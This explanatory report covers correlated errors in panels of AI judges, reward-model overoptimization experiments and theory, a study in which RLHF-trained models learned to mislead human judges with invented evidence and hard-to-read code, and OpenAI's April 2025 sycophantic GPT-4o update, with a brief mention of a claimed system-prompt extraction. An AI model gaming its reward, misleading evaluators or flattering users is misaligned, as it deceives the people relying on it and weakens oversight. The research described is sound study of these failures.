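Developers increasingly use language models as well as people to make the comparisons, because models are much cheaper. Some use a panel of models to make the verdicts more reliable, but the nine that Kohli tested were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The table compares their majority vote with the best single model and with Kohli's calculation of how nine equally skilled but independent judges would have done.

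| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explaining a short story (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison slightly overstates the best judge's accuracy, because Kohli identified that judge with the same answers used to score it. Still, the majority was never clearly better than the best judge. Five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

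Larger panels and other tasks give similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three language models was never more accurate than the best of the three, and on one set of essays it was almost 13 points worse. In 73 of 84 cases where a separate scoring model was confidently wrong, the median of the three language models gave the same wrong answer.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. Sixteen votes from one judge were worth only about two or three independent votes. Keeping only the tests on which two judges' panels were both unanimous made the predictions somewhat more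 accurate but left just 21% of the tests.

Some of the evidence against large panels is weaker than it looks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But on a choice between two answers, adding independent votes should make a judge that is right less than half the time less accurate. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 between 13 judges on two datasets and concluded that no panel of such judges could be worth more than about two independent ones. If 0.49 is the correlation between the judges' scores and not their errors, part of it may reflect judges agreeing because they are right.

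Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. As models improve, their remaining errors may overlap more.

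Weaker models can add variety to a panel because they tend to make different errors from stronger ones. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. However, a panel of three leading models reached 93.3% on the first dataset, so the best panel depends on the task. A developer can identify it only by testing panels on examples that people have judged.

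Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the ten judges' votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each comparison once. A developer who keeps only the training examples on which all the judges agree also keeps the mistakes the judges share, and a reward model trained on those examples will learn them.

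In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how closely a panel's votes matched how 100 people had split on the same question. On three language tasks, 32 AI judges did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges in a small panel with less accurate ones made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Adding more judges of the same kind would have helped even less. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would still be worth fewer than four people.

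## Optimizing against a reward model: what the experiments measured

A reward model that predicts raters' judgments well on ordinary answers may predict them badly on the answers a chatbot learns to give when its developer trains it for a high score. To test this, researchers optimize increasingly hard against one reward model and have a separate judge (people, in a well-known early experiment) assess the results at each stage.

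### Summaries that people stopped liking

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using the feedback method that OpenAI later applied to InstructGPT. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries won 43% of its comparisons. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained with the feedback method won about 70%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, or 65% after a correction for summary length.

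The researchers then wanted to know how far they could push this. They needed a measure of how much the training had changed a model, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For each answer y that the trained model gives, this compares the answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model, and it averages the logarithm of the ratio:

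KL = Σ P_new(y) · ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y)).

If training changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero. Suppose the starting model answers a question with a list half the time, and the trained model does so 90% of the time. Counting only that difference, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each summary's score based on how far the model had moved from the starting model. Relaxing the penalty allowed stronger optimization. Against an early reward model, three settings produced models with KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting model, and an extreme version reached 250. Labelers compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more of it the labelers' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the scores became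 negatively correlated with people's preferences.

At 250 nats, a typical summary was more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely to come from the trained model as from the starting model. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end with a plea such as "pls halp", though they still convey roughly what each post was about.

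Tests of a later reward model of the same size suggest that the pleas came from a learned preference for requests for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that weren't asking for advice, the reward model preferred the altered version 66% of the time. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a closing question would usually have been a sign of a good summary in the training data.

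OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the top 1% of human-written ones. Summaries that the reward model scored higher than that were unlike almost anything people had written for the dataset, which fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

The reward model also became less accurate on moderately optimized summaries. The larger reward model matched labelers' choices on 69.7% of pairs written by a model trained only to imitate people, and on 62.3% of pairs written by the model trained with human feedback. But labelers also agreed less with each other on the second set (60% compared with 71%), so part of the drop is probably because those pairs were closer in quality. Labelers' agreement with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a human summary, fell from about 57% to 50%, which is chance level.

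### A large model in place of the raters

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model as the judge instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called this model the "gold" reward model.

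Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

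They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence from the number of answers, n, without any need to measure it:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

R = d(a − b·d),

and under reinforcement learning

R = d(a − b·ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In both laws, a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends back down.

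Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, which are invented values. The best-of-n law then gives these gold scores:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = a/b = 5. Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so a developer who uses only best-of-n is far more likely to waste computing power than to make the model worse than the original.

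Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Under its law, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, also invented, the gold score peaks at 1.09 when d is 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is 7.4, a KL divergence of 55 nats. The law can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0.

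The best evidence for the best-of-n law is a prediction made in advance, because a curve with two adjustable constants will fit many sets of points. Gao and colleagues chose the law's form using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with 60,000, and the law still predicted the gold scores well.

The two methods can't be compared by KL divergence alone. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence to reach its peak and to overoptimize, partly because some of its changes to a model are unrelated to the score. At equal proxy scores the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average score, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further.

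### The limits of a model as judge

The gold model only predicts human judgment, so these experiments show what happens when one model is used in place of another. The proxies had the same design as the gold model and were trained on its labels. If they also share its errors, an answer that exploits one of those errors will raise both scores and be counted as an improvement. The true decline could therefore start earlier or be steeper than the decline in the gold score.

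Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found evidence of this. They evaluated the same optimized models with both a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies and a general language model not trained on those preferences. The evaluation with the general model revealed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

Human judges in the summarization experiment saw the same rise and fall, so the shape of the curve is not just a product of using a model as judge, though the exact constants might be. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup treats the gold score as correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what the developer wants.

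### Why selecting for a high score goes wrong

In the simplest version of regressional Goodhart, an answer's proxy score equals its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true value is then a fixed fraction of that score:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

with both measured from their averages. If the true value has a variance of 1 and the error 0.5, the fraction is two thirds. The best of 1,000 answers will have a proxy score about 4.0 points above average, of which about 2.6 points are real and 1.3 are luck.

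This makes the reward model too optimistic, but it can't make the answers worse, because two thirds of a higher score is still more than two thirds of a lower one. The gold scores in the experiments did fall, so something else must have caused the drop. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form, in which optimized answers differ so much from the training data that the proxy no longer tracks quality.

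The result also changes if very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analysed heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, while true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To score above 20, an average answer needs an error above 20, and an excellent one, with a true value of 3, needs an error above 17. An error above 17 is only 1.6 times as likely as one above 20, but excellent answers are about 90 times as rare as average ones. Almost every answer that scores above 20 is therefore an ordinary answer with a huge error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the answers above it falls back to that of the starting model.

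If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as the true values, an error of 17 is more than 10²⁴ times as likely as an error of 20. An excellent answer is therefore far more likely to reach the threshold, so a high score remains good evidence of quality.

Penalizing KL divergence doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors. In the example, one answer in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A model could give such answers once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise behave exactly as before. This would raise its average proxy score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two answers. The penalty would barely increase, and users would get no benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can always get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

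The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Ordinary training is unlikely to come across answers that the model gives once in a trillion tries. A developer can also rule out this failure by capping the score. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the true value of the answers can then rise without limit, provided there is no limit on how good an answer can be.

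Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The first model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve. So did the second model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers, though its scores for random text were ambiguous. Sampling can easily miss very rare errors, so they also searched directly for text that would get an extreme score from the second model. Using the best text they found for 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors of these models are light-tailed.

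Light-tailed errors alone don't make optimization safe, because the reassuring theorem also assumes that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails in practice. It failed for the garbled Reddit summaries, where the features that raised their scores also made them bad. Overoptimization can happen without heavy tails if the reward model tends to overrate answers that people dislike.

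### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimization, and it prevents the worst results by keeping the model near its starting point. But Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. At any given KL divergence, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than models trained without it, but about the same gold scores.

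Stopping at the right time requires knowing where the peak is, and the proxy score won't reveal it because it keeps rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, try to calculate a sensible limit from the amount of preference data. They imagine answers whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For large N, the best of N such answers lies about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A KL limit of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about any others, which sets another limit. Together,

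gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is 6.4, so moving further than 6.4 nats can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful distance to 8.7 nats, but the maximum gain by only 17%. Nobody knows p in practice, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise the limit when the dataset grows than for choosing the initial limit.

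Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak rose roughly in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on the square root of M.

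A curve based on ln M itself explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than the proposed law. The experiment is strong evidence that extra data has rapidly diminishing returns, but the results for the smallest proxy don't determine the exact formula. The proposed law fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the improvement may come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons.

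The theory doesn't predict a fall after the peak either. The proof that a developer can come close to the bound uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer the best possible estimate of its true value. Optimizing such a proxy too far would be pointless but harmless. Real proxies do harm because they make confident errors on unfamiliar answers, and the formula doesn't account for the size of those errors.

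Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a correction for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

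### Larger reward models and fresh labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the constant b, which controls the decline in the gold score, fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the best-of-n example, halving b from 0.16 to 0.08 would raise the gold score at 1,400 answers from 1.0 to 1.5 and double the distance to the peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

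Larger reward models are only modestly more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling its training data raised it by about 1.1. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with up to three billion parameters still gave the answers selected by their scores too high a rating, compared with the scores from other reward models trained on the same preferences.

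The size of the language model being optimized could also matter, since a more capable model might be better at finding a reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this. Their larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence about today's much larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of research on size and alignment, still cites this comparison for the effect of size on reward-model overoptimization. It also cites experiments in other settings where the reward was badly specified and more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true one.

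A developer can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. If the law applies afresh in each round with the same constants, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, the gain at d = 7.4 would be zero with a single reward model, 2.0 with two rounds, 3.2 with three and 4.1 with four. Each extra round adds less than the one before, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also stresses. These figures are probably too optimistic because later rounds may have less room for improvement. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it.

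### Ensembles that share their mistakes

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others will not. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model on human preferences five times, again with different seeds.

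The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but they disagreed much more on optimized ones. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

The table shows how often summaries chosen by the largest reward models beat those of the starting model, according to a still larger reward model.

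| Method of scoring | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The most varied ensemble eliminated about a third of the single model's losses, and an ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining eliminated about a seventh. Cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, did about as well as a simple average. Reinforcement learning was also least likely to overoptimize against the varied ensembles.

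But ensembles didn't eliminate the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. When they trained a model to write better summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When they trained one for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so averaging the scores could not correct them.

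This is the problem of correlated signals again, and optimization makes it worse by pushing the language model toward the shared errors. Disagreement within the ensemble is an unreliable sign of these errors because, far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate the same pattern in the same wrong direction and agree completely.

It is unclear why the reward models favoured lists. Lists were equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the preference data doesn't obviously explain the bias. The models may have learned to associate lists with better answers during pretraining, since they were all trained on the same web text. Models pretrained on different text might share fewer errors, but the experiment didn't include any.

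Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and much of the later research tries to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs. Some attach several scoring layers to one shared network, some give each member a small set of extra weights, and some average the weights of several reward models into a single model. Others route each answer to specialised parts of a larger network, which usually makes scoring slower. In one comparison, extra weights worked better than extra scoring layers. Designs built on a single pretrained network lack the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, so their members will probably share more errors.

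Another recent approach is to have the reward model reason in writing before it gives a score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make these models more robust to overoptimization.

By late 2026, researchers had found the same rise and fall with human judges, with several kinds of model judge, and with and without a separate reward model. The remedies usually delay or reduce the fall. The newest law is still based on experiments that used a model judge and selected among finished answers. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual training as the next things to test.

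### Approval without correctness

In all these experiments, the reward model failed to predict the judge. A reward model can also predict people's approval correctly and still train a chatbot badly, if people approve of the wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks where they could check the truth. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

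In one task, Wen and colleagues trained a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, a general one trained on the public's comparisons of chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena, and a specialised one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest available tests. They chose this reward after noticing that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

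They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs, without telling them whether an output came from before or after the training. The judges had three minutes per argument and ten per program, and earned more when they were right.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
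| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more accurate. After training with the specialised reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

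The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage, and no longer contradicted themselves within an argument. Their programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 27%, but only the original model's program failed the judge's tests.

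Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs after the training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. A few gullible judges can't account for the results either, because 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task, made more errors after the training than before.

The time limits are a more serious objection. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one of the passages, so a judge with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument. The people who established the correct answers had unlimited time and might not have been fooled. However, the specialised reward model was trained on data from people who had no time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. Ordinary users also tend to judge chatbots quickly. The experiment used models with seven billion parameters, so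 it can't show how large the effect would be with current ones.

The remedies for overoptimization mostly address the gap between the reward model and the raters. A larger reward model or a more varied ensemble would predict these raters more accurately, so it would reward persuasive wrong answers as they did. Keeping the trained model close to its starting point would limit the damage, but also any real improvement. A developer who judged the results by human approval would have concluded that all three training runs had succeeded.

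Examining the model's internal activity didn't help either. Earlier research had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads such activity, to recognise when a model was writing code that its developers had trained it to sabotage, and the probe was almost perfect. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own trained model, it was little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs. Nobody had trained this model to deceive, so it may have had no internal sign of deception to detect.

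When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models gave more correct answers, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model misleading. But developers can reward correctness only when they can check the answers, which they can't do for many of the things people ask a chatbot.

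## GPT-4o in April 2025, and checking predictors with direct judgments

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' approval. Users liked it in a small trial, but it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when a correction would serve them better. Two OpenAI posts describe the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). The posts openly discuss the decision to release it but give no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong each piece of evidence was.

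### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for many users, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI updated the model every few months, using reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The signals measured whether answers were correct, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

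The April update changed several things at once, including how the model used newer data and its memory of the user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison cites its praise for an absurd business idea (Willison (2025)).

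OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Some later summaries are less cautious. For example, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models affect novices, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new thumbs signal. OpenAI could have tested that by retraining the model without the signal, but it has not published such a test.

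The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which supposedly told the model to match the user's "vibe". If the text was genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction rather than from training. OpenAI first changed the prompt but also restored the old model, so it evidently didn't consider a new prompt sufficient.

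### What OpenAI knew before the release

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing | The opinions of staff who knew the Model Spec well | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off |

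No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

The target judgment was whether the model followed the Model Spec, including its guidance against sycophancy, and served users well over time. The offline tests and the A/B test were earlier signals of that judgment. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because thumbs ratings were among its measures. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and then score better on a test that counts them.

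The hands-on testers came closest to a direct judgment, since they read the answers with the company's standard in mind, but their warning was vague. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out well. If testers complained about every update, this complaint was weak evidence of a problem. A record of past complaints and outcomes would have let the company estimate how much weight to give the testers' complaints.

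### How approval becomes flattery

People's preference for agreement seems fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated a claim the user had made. Many pairs were tied.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Tied | Preferred answer less validating |
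|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating answer 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, people chose it two points less often.

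Optimization can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with probability

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r is the reward model's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If agreeing answers all score Δ points higher than correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βΔ).

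Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores 0.36 points higher than the other. If the starting model agreed with 20% of mistakes, training on this same preference would raise that to 26% with an optimization strength of β = 1 and to 52% with β = 4. A starting model that never agreed with the mistake would not change, because this kind of training can only reweight answers the model already gives.

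Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Approval-based training can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

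Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. If the conjecture is right, ratings from independent readers would be a safer training signal.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

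OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Its April post promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

According to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI had also begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. Early measurements of real use found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But the sycophancy score is itself a predictor, and a model trained to improve that score could learn forms of flattery that it misses. Tests of models older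 than GPT-5, which Anthropic published the same month, found some sycophancy in every OpenAI and Anthropic model tested except OpenAI's o3.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several developers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

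The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two related experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to return, so a developer who measured approval and return visits would have seen an improvement.

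Nobody knew who was at fault in this experiment's conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot's criticism. The conclusion is firmer for the experiments with invented conflicts, which were based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were also larger in those experiments.

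Sycophancy also depends on how people use a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The greater personalization OpenAI promised in April could therefore increase sycophancy, although letting users choose a blunt personality could reduce it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sycophancy grows when a model repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback, and that it sometimes grows more in more capable models.

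Other tests may exaggerate the problem. A common method is to challenge a model's answer and count how often the model changes it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models could reason in full, a challenge led them to correct a wrong answer more often than to abandon a right one. A test that cuts the reply short, or counts only abandoned right answers, would miss this benefit.

### The case for immediate approval

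One could argue that the A/B test was itself a direct judgment, and the one that mattered, because OpenAI's users preferred the new model and the product is for them. On this view, the company overruled its users in favour of a standard that its own staff had written. A user who wants encouragement before a difficult conversation may fully understand that this is what they are getting.

Immediate ratings are also cheap to collect, up to date, and hard for a developer to reinterpret in its own favor. "Long-term satisfaction" is vaguer, and a company could use it to justify almost anything. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a model trained to resist its users could become needlessly argumentative.

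The right amount of agreement depends on what people want from the model. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences but questioned how Cheng and colleagues interpreted their results. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accepted that the right human baseline depends on whether people treat the AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and that any single baseline is imperfect.

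These are good reasons to include immediate approval in the target, but it can't be the whole target. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an accurate answer, and may give a thumbs-up to a false one that they would reject if they knew it was false. The user's approval also leaves out other people. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the person on the other side had no say in whether the chatbot's advice was good.

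Users may also have changed their own judgment of GPT-4o. OpenAI says user feedback was one of the reasons it withdrew the update, but doesn't say whether ratings fell or a minority complained loudly. A developer can reduce the conflict by asking users to rate advice later, for instance after a week, when they have seen some of its consequences.

### Correcting a predictor with a small audit

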